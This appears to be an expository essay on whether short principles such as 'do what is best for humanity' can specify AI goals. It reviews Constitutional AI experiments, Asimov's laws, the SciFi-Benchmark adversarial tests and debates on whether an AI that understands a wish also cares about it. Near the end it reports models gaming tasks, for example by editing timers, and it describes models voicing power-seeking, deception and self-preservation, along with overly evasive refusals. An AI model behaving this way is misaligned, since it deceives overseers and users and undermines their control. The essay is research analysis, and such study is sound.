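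*P*(A is better) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Training adjusts the scores until this probability is close to 0.8, which happens when A scores about 1.39 more than B.

The assistant learns only from the scores, so it doesn't need to read the principle. The scores approximate the feedback model's choices, which depend on how that model interprets the principle. A mistake in either the interpretation or the scores can give the assistant a different goal from the one in the principle.

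### One principle instead of a list

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested whether a single general principle could replace a detailed constitution, using models with up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They began with 44 questions about five worrying traits: desire for power, desire for survival, desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They then used a language model to generate further traits and 97,706 questions. The researchers said they were studying models' statements about such desires and weren't claiming that models have them.

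The "single" principle was a set of nine wordings, and the feedback model received one at random for each comparison. Earlier work had found that mixing principles made the preference model more robust. Two wordings refer to the preferences of someone who loves humanity or cares only about human welfare. Four concern threats, risks or harm to humanity. The other three concern whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests or desires.

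Those last three wordings give a strong hint, because many of the tests measured whether a model expressed an interest in its own power or survival. The feedback model also saw a few worked examples before each choice. The experiment therefore tested a short constitution with some help, not the bare sentence "do what is best for humanity".

For comparison, Kundu and colleagues wrote a more specific constitution with four principles for each of the five traits. They trained one preference model with it and another with the general wordings, using the same questions and answers. The model trained with the general wordings did slightly worse overall but nearly as well on some traits. It did worst on insistence on an identity, choosing the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good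 for humanity. People would probably disagree about it too.

Preference models with 6.4 to 52 billion parameters learned little about most of the traits from the general wordings, but performance jumped at 175 billion. All of them learned from the same choices, made by a feedback model of the largest size, so worse data doesn't explain why the smaller ones did poorly. They apparently couldn't find the pattern behind the choices. This fits the idea that how short a wish can be depends on how well the system models human concepts.

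The most surprising result concerned ordinary harm, such as offensive language or advice on breaking the law. Kundu and colleagues collected 500 pairs of answers for which four people had independently agreed which answer was less harmful. The largest preference model trained with the general wordings picked that answer more often than a model of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The general wordings don't mention insults or crime, and the training questions weren't about them either.

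### Harmless or merely evasive

Kundu and colleagues then trained three assistants from the same starting point. They trained the first on the general wordings alone, the second on those wordings and 97,706 human judgements about which answers were more helpful, and the third on the same judgements and Anthropic's earlier, longer constitution.

The differences show up when the models are asked what they would do if others might take away something they needed to survive. A model trained only to be helpful had said it would keep the thing secret, deceive people and use force if necessary.

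| Training | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| Longer constitution and helpfulness | Hide it, find allies and build up enough power to deter others |
| General wordings and helpfulness | Avoid deception and harm, and work with people to decide what should happen |
| General wordings only | Decline to discuss it and recommend asking a human expert |

People talked with the assistants and compared their answers. They found the assistant trained on the general wordings and for helpfulness about as helpful as the one with the longer constitution, and nearly as harmless. The assistant trained on the general wordings also expressed much less desire for power or survival.

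The training questions may explain much of the difference in the results on power. The assistant with the longer constitution had learned about harm from conversations in which people tried to get dangerous or offensive answers, while the others had learned from questions about traits such as wanting power. This put the general wordings at a disadvantage on ordinary harm, so it is more impressive that they nearly matched the longer constitution there.

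The assistant trained on the general wordings alone was reasonably good at first but became evasive as training continued. Kundu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of helpfulness data. An assistant that refuses to discuss power can't express a desire for it, so evasion is an easy way to score well.

How harmful this assistant seemed depended on the measure. An automatic rating of the harm each conversation did ranked it the safest of the three. But its results got worse with further training when people compared pairs of answers, with instructions to mark down evasion if both answers were harmless. Evasion has the same weakness as "do nothing", and the researchers dealt with it by adding tens of thousands of human judgements about helpfulness, which the one-sentence wish does not include.

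Some other tests were less informative than hoped. In one set, the models had to say whether they would make a statement such as "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country." Both assistants trained on the general wordings answered "No" to almost everything. Their longer answers explained that an AI shouldn't express opinions on such matters, so a "No" didn't mean disagreement. On separate questions about the risks of advanced AI, these two assistants expressed significantly less interest in power, wealth, survival and cooperation with other AIs, but their answers about accepting correction were similar to those of the other models.

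### Who decides what is best

Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their approach leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture and on the language and period of the training text. Nobody can read the interpretation directly, because it is spread across billions of parameters. They also don't know whether the approach reduces discrimination or favours some groups over others.

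Suppose a government asks an assistant whether to build a dam that would provide electricity for ten million people but flood the valley where a small community has lived for centuries. "Best for humanity" could mean the greatest total benefit, which would probably favor the dam. It could also mean that nobody should lose their home for other people's convenience. A detailed constitution could include a rule about forced resettlement, which people could read and argue about before anyone used the system. With the one-sentence version, they could learn how the model would answer only by asking it, and a slightly different question might get a different answer.

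The assistants in the experiment mostly left such questions to people. This is a sensible interpretation of the principle for a chatbot, and it may be why the results look reassuring. But an AI in charge of the dam's construction couldn't stay neutral, because either building or waiting would favour one side.

The experiment also tested a fairly weak version of the wish, because the assistants learned to write answers that seemed to put humanity first but had no power to change the world in humanity's interest. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a general principle may appear robustly harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways. They also say that removing the outward signs of a bad trait may not make a system safer, especially if it can distinguish its stated goals from its hidden ones.

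### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known short constitution is much older than language models. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story *Runaround* (1942):

1. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

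The plot depends on a case the laws handle badly, though they seem to cover the main dangers. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch a substance that people on Mercury urgently need. The substance is in a place that is dangerous to Speedy, so the Third Law drives it back as it gets close. As it moves away, the danger falls and the order outweighs the Third Law, so it turns round again. The people find it running in circles. They can't reason it out of the loop, but one of them deliberately walks into danger, and the First Law overrides the other laws.

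A strict reading of the laws would have avoided the problem, because obeying orders comes before self-protection. The robot gets stuck because its builders made the laws compete as forces of varying strength. A correct wording can still fail if the system applies it wrongly. The large gaps between Nayebi's safety weights are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

Asimov later added a law, ranked above the other three, that forbids a robot from harming humanity or letting it come to harm. This is close to "do what is best for humanity", and it is much harder to apply than a ban on injuring people, since a robot could use it to justify sacrificing some people.

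For decades, nobody could have tested such laws on a real robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists' 2009 complaint that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle, because developers can now instruct them with rules written in ordinary English.

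### Short and long rules under attack

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, used science fiction to compare constitutions of very different lengths. The researchers had a language model recall moments from 824 films, books and other works in which an AI or robot had to make a decision, then turn them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people judged the answers to 51 of the questions, taken from six works including *Runaround*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

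The researchers put a constitution into the instructions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and asked it whether each answer violated the constitution. Unlike Kundu and colleagues, they didn't train the model on the rules. They counted a judgement as correct if it matched what the three people thought.

They also ran an adversarial version in which the instructions told the model to reverse its understanding of good and bad. This simulates an attack on the model and tests whether the written rules can still guide a system whose judgement has gone wrong.

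The longest constitutions came from the stories. A language model wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions, and a program combined them into a list, leaving out rules that overlapped with more important ones. The model then looked for ethical problems in each rule and "amended" it to fix them. For example, one rule inspired by the play *R.U.R.* allowed a robot to use violence against people in self-defence. After several amendments, the rule prohibited self-defence whenever a person might get hurt.

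| Constitution | Characters | Correct, normal | Correct, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| The same, amended twice | 185 | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 91.0% | 41.3% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,232 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| A similar list of 128 rules, amended ten times | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

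Under normal instructions, the length of the constitution made almost no difference. The model got one more answer right out of 189 with the longest constitution than with the one-line rule, although the longest has about 10,000 times as many characters. The model could already roughly predict what the three people would think, so a short reminder was enough.

Under the adversarial attack, however, the one-line rule did worse than random guessing, which would get about 51% right. To apply the rule, the model has to decide what is best, and the attack reverses its idea of what "best" means. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" doesn't have this weakness, because a model can check whether a robot has left the area without deciding whether leaving is good. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that longer constitutions survive the attack better because they leave less room for interpretation.

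Longer instructions don't always score higher, however. Ten amendments made the Three Laws three times as long but lowered their adversarial score from 70.9% to 41.3%. Two amendments to the one-line rule added only 155 characters and raised its score by 26 points. Amending a rule is a kind of automatic patching, and these results show that a patch can make a rule stronger or weaker, so the researchers recommend testing every amendment.

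The 185-character version may be the most interesting entry in the table for anyone looking for a simple safe wish, because it is only a sentence or two long and did about as well as the Three Laws. But with this version, the model still gave the wrong answer in almost three cases out of ten when it was under attack.

### What the scores leave out

The 189 answers are the ones on which all three people agreed, and these were probably the easiest. Including answers on which only two of the three agreed lowered the one-line rule's normal score to 84.4%. Three people are a very small sample of humanity, although most of the questions aren't very controversial. Nearly everyone would object to a nuclear attack on major cities, for example.

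The row with no constitution isn't directly comparable with the others. There were no rules for an answer to violate, so the researchers had to ask whether each answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question. Some of the rise from 79.4% to 91.0% may therefore come from the change of question rather than the rule.

The top adversarial score may also be partly due to luck. The researchers tried 182 constitutions on the same answers and reported the best. Similar 128-rule constitutions with two and five rounds of amendments scored 85.2% and 83.6%, and a score near 85% on 189 answers could easily be off by five points. Chance might explain the advantage of ten rounds of amendments over two, but the general advantage of detailed constitutions over the one-line rule is much too large to be chance.

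The model wrote the questions from memory, and one based on *Runaround* mistakenly swaps the Second and Third Laws. The model may also do well partly because its training data included the stories and people's reactions to them.

A more basic limit is that the model only judged actions described to it and didn't have to choose or carry out any itself. In one question, an AI tasked with making paperclips considers using people as raw material. The model rejected this, and kept rejecting similar plans when the researchers tried to persuade it to accept them. They conclude that the paperclip disaster is unlikely, because an AI that misunderstood its instructions so badly probably wouldn't be capable enough to take over the world. But Bostrom's AI understands what its makers meant and doesn't care, so a test of understanding can't rule out such an AI.

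The researchers examined all 12 mistakes that the model made with one of the long constitutions, which had 159,180 characters. In one case, an AI that manages power grids and factories has found a more efficient way to organise society. The three people approved of leaving society as it was, but the model considered this a violation because, under the constitution, it should look for chances to improve people's lives. In another, an AI assigned to create a better world keeps studying human values before acting. The people approved again, but the model objected that delay would allow harm to continue. In a third, a humanoid robot lets scientists dissect it, and the model objected because the rules protect sentient beings, including the robot.

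In all three cases, the long constitution made restraint look wrong. Sermanet and colleagues consider some of the model's objections reasonable. A few errors of this kind don't matter much in a quiz, but they would matter more in an AI that controls power grids. A detailed constitution can apparently give a system more reasons to act as well as more limits, and a strong optimiser would search for plans that those reasons justify.

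The longest constitution is hard to use because it runs to 309,457 characters, about the length of a short novel. Few people would read it all or notice a dangerous rule, and processing the whole text slows the model down. The researchers don't recommend using any of the generated constitutions without careful human review, and they think the best choice would be the shortest one that performs well.

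### Everyday dangers

Real robots are more likely to put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy than to make the spectacular mistakes that science fiction is mostly about. The ASIMOV benchmark, from the group that made SciFi-Benchmark, covers these everyday mistakes. It contains pictures of homes and offices, some with hazards that an image generator has added, and situations based on hospital injury reports. In one situation, a man slicing carrots forgets to use the guard on the slicer. In another, a school cleaner must decide whether to put up a sign after mopping the floor. The benchmark also includes the science fiction questions.

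In their first paper on the benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues report that the best generated constitution matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more than any constitution written by people. This advantage seems to come mainly from the adversarial tests. The results given in *SciFi-Benchmark* for the same collection show how little the rules matter under normal instructions:

| Constitution | Correct, normal | Correct, adversarial |
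|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Do no harm" | 86.3% | 55.0% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 85.9% | 48.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |

The three-word rule did slightly better than the Three Laws under normal conditions, but considerably worse when someone was attacking the model. The model gets most everyday cases right without any rules, so a high score for a short rule is mostly evidence about the model. The same rule would work less well in a model with worse judgement.

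Sermanet and colleagues write that very short constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well-intended, and that human societies need long and specific constitutions too. They don't propose a universal constitution for robots, because the right rules depend on local law, culture and the kind of work a robot does. For example, a rule about staying inside a fence is useful in a factory but pointless in a kitchen.

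The attack in these tests corrupts the model's idea of good and bad but leaves the constitution intact. Someone able to rewrite a model's instructions could often delete the constitution as well, so long constitutions may protect a system better against its own bad judgement than against a determined attacker.

### Principles and precedents

Lawyers have long worked with short phrases that others must interpret. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Caputo (2026) compares a language model applying a principle to a judge applying the law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on a legal document, the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

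A judge works out what a word like "negligence" means by finding the pattern in how earlier courts decided similar cases and extending it to the new one, rather than by consulting a dictionary. Her decision becomes a precedent for later judges. The rule can stay short because the record of decisions supplies much of its meaning. Some AI researchers are trying something similar by giving models a collection of decided cases along with a set of principles.

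Precedents might help with "do what is best for humanity". A panel could decide what an AI should do about the dam, record its reasons, and let the AI apply them to the next dispute over resettlement. The worked examples that Kundu and colleagues showed their feedback model were a small step in this direction. Precedents would make the model's interpretation easier to check, since people could compare its decisions with earlier ones.

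They wouldn't settle everything. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw two obstacles to making rules for the future: "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim." A very capable AI might reduce the ignorance by making better predictions. The uncertainty about aims is harder to remove. If people haven't decided how much the comfort of ten million should count against the homes of a few hundred, there may be no right answer to find in the AI's training text or in any earlier case. When precedents support more than one decision, a judge has to choose by appealing to values such as justice, and a model would have to do the same.

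A judge's mistakes are also easier to correct than an AI's. She publishes her reasons, a higher court can overrule her, and a legislature can change the law. Many of these safeguards work slowly, but so do the courts. An AI that made thousands of decisions a second could apply a bad interpretation everywhere before anyone able to stop it heard the first appeal.

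## Whether it is enough that the AI understands the wish

If the man outside the burning building had a modern language model instead of an Outcome Pump and asked it whether he wanted the gas main to explode, it would answer no. Some people conclude that the old worry about badly worded wishes is out of date. Others reply that the worry was never about whether a machine would understand the wish.

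The two sides often talk past each other, because "the AI understands what we want" can refer to any of four achievements:

- Prediction is the ability to work out what people would want or approve of.
- A usable score lets people get those judgements out of the system and apply them to any outcome they can describe.
- Motive means that the system chooses its own actions by that score.
- Reliability under search means that the score stays accurate when a strong optimiser looks through a vast number of plans for the one that scores highest.

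A confidence trickster is excellent at predicting what his victims want, but they can't use his knowledge because he lies to them, and having it doesn't make him want to help them. Reliability can also fail on its own through Goodhart's law. For example, a restaurant guide becomes less reliable when restaurants start designing their menus for its inspectors.

### Whether a clever machine would notice the mistake

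Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would see that the literal reading of its instructions was absurd. His title refers to a magazine article that imagined a computer maximising human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore thought it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it made the same proposal.

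His argument relies on any advanced AI knowing that it can make mistakes. Many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often has to cut a search short. Its programmers' objection to the drip is evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expected a machine designed with this contradiction to notice it and redesign itself.

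He thought people accepted the doctrine because they pictured AI as a logic engine that works through explicit statements and maximises a utility function. Nobody had built such a machine with human-level abilities, whereas about seven billion human brains already existed. A brain settles on an answer that fits many weak constraints at once. He expected a machine built along similar lines to take far more context into account than a logic engine would.

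*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) gives the argument a more persuasive form. Before trusting an AI with human happiness, programmers would test it on many small tasks, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights, or writing a sonnet. Each request depends on context that the words leave out. An AI that ignored enough context to mistake a dopamine drip for happiness would probably also have written a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks, and so would have failed its tests long before anyone gave it power.

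This is a good argument against the worry that an AI will misunderstand the wish. Language models have since provided evidence for it, because the ones that can do difficult work can usually also tell what a request means.

### Knowing without caring

The standard reply, which Bostrom gave about the wish for happiness, is that the AI may know what its programmers meant and still have a different goal. His general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, adds that such an AI would listen to its programmers' protests and update its beliefs, but that they had not programmed it to want what they want.

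An invented example shows why the programmers' protests might make no difference. Two AIs compare electrodes, which would produce 100 units of happiness, with better lives, which would produce 70. One AI maximises happiness. The other maximises happiness multiplied by the chance that it is the kind its programmers meant. At first, both put this chance at 80% for the electrodes and 95% for better lives. Then the programmers protest, and both lower the figure for the electrodes to 1%.

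| Plan | Score for happiness alone | Score for intended happiness, before the protest | Score for intended happiness, after the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 100 | 80 | 1 |
| Better lives | 70 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

Both AIs believe the programmers, but only the second changes its plan, because only its score depends on what they meant. The first AI can still accept that it is wrong about how to produce happiness. If the programmers proved that the electrodes would cause seizures and produce only 60 units of happiness, it would switch at once to giving people better lives. But even if it doubted all of its beliefs about how to produce happiness, it would have no reason to pursue anything else.

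Loosemore's prediction that the AI would redesign itself therefore assumes that it already cares what its programmers intended. He makes a stronger case for another suggestion, code that checks the AI's goal against what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked how it could do so if it had to consult them before acting. That is a fair question about an AI that really can't act without permission, but Yudkowsky's warning applies to one that treats their approval as a quantity to increase.

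People also understand purposes they don't share. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the example of contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but people who learn this don't start finding contraceptives abhorrent.

Giving the AI the second goal in the table is the obvious fix, but programmers would still have to specify that goal correctly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose 2013 essay supplied the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care, considered a version in which programmers tell a simple early AI to abandon its first values once it is clever enough to understand better ones. They would have to turn that instruction into code while the AI is still too simple to understand it or help them write it. If they get the code slightly wrong, the AI will later understand their mistake but have no reason to correct it.

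Besides its point about motive, Bensinger's argument assumes that the AI gains understanding after the programmers have fixed its goal. Sotala, who had previously argued MIRI's side, was already less sure of this in 2015. He pointed out that a learning algorithm trained only to recognise valid English sentences also picked up many regularities of the world. Human concepts might therefore be complicated without being very hard to learn.

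He still saw ways for an AI to learn the right behaviour without the values behind it. It might behave well only while people could hold it to account, as some humans do before they gain power. He also described a popular, even charismatic person with strong psychopathic traits who believed until quite late in life that crying was a social strategy for getting sympathy. An AI could similarly pass every test of its conduct while misunderstanding the purpose of that conduct.

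### Whether learning a goal leads to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried another way to connect what an AI knows with what it cares about. He argued that programmers can't write down a complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goal. To do this, it would have to reason about what the goal should be, which might lead it to consider other people.

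Even an AI told to "maximise paperclips" has a lot to learn about what counts as a paperclip. It has to learn whether to count a staple, a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps when someone uses it. Most importantly, it has to learn whether an object still counts if it can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. The AI is much less dangerous if paperclips have to be useful to count.

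Learning a final goal seems paradoxical. To tell a better version of the goal from a worse one, the AI needs a standard, and that standard then looks like its real goal. Without a standard, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence, meaning that the AI looks for the version of its goal that best fits its beliefs and other aims, without treating any of them as fixed.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money, she books an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts with its later selves. For an AI that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp difference between a later self and a separate successor,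 so it will want its successors to share its aims.

Petersen then applies the same reasoning backwards. The AI is a successor of its designers, so their purposes help determine its goal, and they presumably wanted paperclips that hold paper. Even a mad scientist out for revenge would be part of a longer chain of successors, with no sharp line between her goals and other people's. The AI ends up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's, which Petersen considers very close to ethical reasoning.

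The backward step is the weakest. An agent has good reason to make its successors share its aims, because that helps achieve them, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' aims, as contraception again shows. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to write down, such as making copies of a paperclip with an exactly specified alloy, shape and size. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

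His argument works better for an AI that is still unsure of its goal, because that AI has a reason to find out what its designers meant. Once it settles on an answer, it no longer has that reason, even if the answer is wrong.

### A score that anyone can read

Barnett (2023) reopened the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, after OpenAI released GPT-4. MIRI had treated it as a hard problem to specify a usable score for how valuable outcomes are, and Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett argued that GPT-4 seemed to have made a lot of progress on that task. He didn't claim that MIRI's researchers had expected AIs to misunderstand people.

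A system that only predicts people well might lie about its predictions or withhold them. GPT-4 usually gave a sensible answer that anyone could read when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. It also generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to a later model and use its judgement as a score, about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

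Barnett thought an ordinary person's judgement was a high enough standard, because Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about the judgements "you would make". Barnett also quotes a MIRI researcher who conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language so well so early.

In the discussion that followed, a reader summarised Barnett's position as a very short wish, a piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is equally short, and that nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. Others objected that the person on the phone would know too little about the decision and think too slowly, while a language model built into the AI could share the AI's information and keep up with it.

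The phone call shows that a short wish can still be a poor one, because the result depends on who answers. A good language model is probably a better choice than a random stranger, and the constitution tests suggest that such a model would agree with people on most easy cases. But the AI also has to care about the answer, and Barnett said explicitly that he hadn't solved that problem.

### What has to go into the AI

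Yudkowsky responded in his 2024 note that the essay had always been about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before it is safe to give the system enormous power, not about what an AI can predict. He guesses a few tens of thousands of bits, and uses 13,333 as an example. He makes no claim in the essay about how hard it is to get them in, which might be as easy as having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

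These figures make the conclusion less daunting than it sounds. In plain text, 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters, or less than a page. Yudkowsky stresses that the number is hard to estimate and that anything from a hundred to a billion bits would make the same point. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so by his account an entire human morality could be as short as a sentence or as long as a small library.

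Barnett agreed that the essay might be right in this narrow sense, but he objected to its use in a larger argument that AI would be hard to make safe. He argued that if developers have a program that scores outcomes well, they can connect its output directly to an AI. The AI then only has to care about that output, rather than about everything people value.

Yudkowsky answered that the score has to exist somewhere in the physical world. Suppose it comes from a person pressing a button. An AI that investigates what controls the button will find that it can drug the person or build a robot to press the button instead. Replacing the person with a computer chip doesn't obviously help, since the AI could tamper with the chip. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and developers can use tools with no goals of their own to help them check. By this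 stage, their dispute had moved from prediction to whether anyone could make an AI act on a good score without tampering with it.

One reply to Yudkowsky framed Barnett's strongest point as one about timing. An AI can't care about what it doesn't understand, and it once seemed that an AI able to understand human values would already be powerful enough to kill everyone if it didn't share them. But language models came to understand those values fairly well while they were still weak. Developers can therefore train an AI on concepts it already has, which removes one of the obstacles Bensinger described. The reply also warned that the training could still produce an AI that only pretends to care.

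Another respondent asked Yudkowsky what evidence would count against his view. One suggestion was a model that matched the top 1% of people on months-long projects, did what people meant, and let them shut it down. Another was a shop selling strawberries copied cell by cell while everyone was still alive. The question is reasonable, because a theory that predicts trouble only above some unstated level of ability is very hard to test before the trouble starts.

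### Solving problems the way people do

In January 2025, a LessWrong reader asked whether language models had at least partly solved the problem in Yudkowsky's essay, since the models could explain how to rescue a grandmother from a fire without suggesting explosives. One reply was that this is enough for problems whose solutions appear in the training data, but that the essay is about machines that can find solutions far outside that data.

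A longer answer covered two reasons for optimism. The weaker one is that models can answer questions about people's wishes. If that were enough, a human adviser would already have solved the problem. People understand their own wishes poorly, so their answers aren't a safe target for a powerful optimiser. The better reason is that when someone asks a model to solve a problem, it tends to do so in a human way. This deals with the hidden complexity, but only while people keep using the model like this.

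Developers have strong reasons to use models in other ways, such as training a model to reason at length towards a correct answer or combining many copies into something like a large organisation. In the answer's example, the part of the organisation responsible for putting out a fire doesn't know that there is a grandmother in the house, so it chooses to collapse the building to smother the flames. The copy that makes this decision never considers the grandmother, even though every copy might give an excellent answer if asked about her.

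This is the same protection that a quantilizer gets from its trusted source, and that the Outcome Pump got from ordinary futures when the man made a modest wish. In all three cases, the safety comes from staying close to what people usually do. The protection weakens as problems get harder, and people mainly want a powerful AI for problems they can't solve themselves.

### Pointing with a phrase

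By 2026, some people thought the essay's conclusion needed an exception. They argued that there may be no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality unless the AI has already read trillions of words about what people want and how they rescue each other from fires. Under this view, developers can then point to what the AI has learned, and a phrase in ordinary language is the best way to do so. One commentator estimated that human values amount to about a gigabyte of data, which nobody could write out correctly on the first try. That is eight times Yudkowsky's upper limit, but the size hardly matters if the model already contains the data.

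The third measure of simplicity is the length of a wish for a system that already has a model of human concepts. By this measure, "do what is best for humanity" may well be short, but then many other goals are short too. Suppose that a 20-bit pointer is enough to pick out any familiar concept. There are about a million such pointers, and one might lead to "what is good for the user" while another leads to "what the user will rate highly". Training that rewards good ratings is consistent with both goals. One researcher in the 2023 discussion said the central question is which goal is simplest among those that a system can find in its model of the world and that also do well in training.

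Even so, choosing among a million goals is far easier than searching through every possible string of 13,333 bits. Barnett's side is right that this is real progress, but it is progress on specifying the goal. A developer still needs some way to make the AI follow the right pointer.

Yudkowsky also doubts that models have learned the concepts a wish would need to refer to. In 2023 he said he wouldn't put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather instil corrigibility, low impact or limited optimisation, which he said are missing from the training text because humans don't have those values. Another reader replied that people write about these ideas, so models must have learned something about them. But Potham and Harms had to invent a new word because models connected "corrigibility" with so many other things, which suggests that a concept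 can be in the training text and still be hard to pick out with a phrase.

Reliability under search remains a problem even if the pointer leads to the right concept. Suppose a model judges 9,999 out of every 10,000 plans correctly, but gives the remaining one, a terrible plan, the highest possible score. If its developers check it on 1,000 random plans, they have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. An optimiser that searches 100,000 random plans for the highest score will almost certainly find at least one of the terrible ones. A model can therefore be good enough to advise people and still be unsafe as the target of a powerful search.

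One participant in the 2023 discussion thought existing models cared about people's preferences to some extent. He thought the hard part was getting a powerful AI to care about them robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down when it optimised harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without filters on its inputs and outputs.

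### Models that know they are cheating

Experiments on current systems can test part of this dispute. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in 2025 that models had gamed some of the tasks it set them. When METR asked, the models said users wouldn't want them to behave like this.

A model asked to make a program run faster might game the task by editing the timer so that the program appears to finish almost instantly. When asked whether the user would be happy with this, it might answer no. In that case, the model has correctly predicted the user's wishes and stated them in a usable form, but they didn't determine what it did.

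This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding a wish is enough. It is a particular problem for Loosemore's view, because language models are neural networks, which are much closer to the context-sensitive systems he trusted than to the logic engines he criticised. It also weakens the reply that models carry out instructions as people intend, as well as understanding them. They often do, but the same model can follow the intention in one task and exploit the scoring in another.

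It is less clear from the evidence what the models' goals are. Training that rewards high scores may have given them a general aim of scoring well, or it may have taught them tricks for familiar situations without any broader aim. A model may also fail to consider the user's wishes while it works, and think of them only when asked. Its answer could also be a product of training, since people tend to reward a model for admitting a fault. None of these explanations requires a settled plan to deceive, and the last two might need quite different remedies.

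In Hudson's coding experiment, models cheated in most runs even though the warning about the monitor told them from the start that cheating was unwanted. This is some evidence against the idea that they forget what people want. But they had no honest way to pass the tests, so they faced two conflicting instructions. A better test would give a model an honest way to succeed and have it state what the user wants just before it begins.

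The problem persists in more capable models. In June 2026, METR found that cheating made the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to score. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if those 20 tasks are left out. None of these figures shows how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved honestly.

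In METR's tests, people were looking for this behaviour and could inspect what the models had done. Barnett's hope that judging work is easier than producing it depends on people remaining able to inspect it. A falsified timer is easy to recognise once someone looks at the code. If a much stronger system exploited a flaw in how its design for a new drug or a power grid was scored, its overseers might have to understand the whole design before they could tell that it had cheated.
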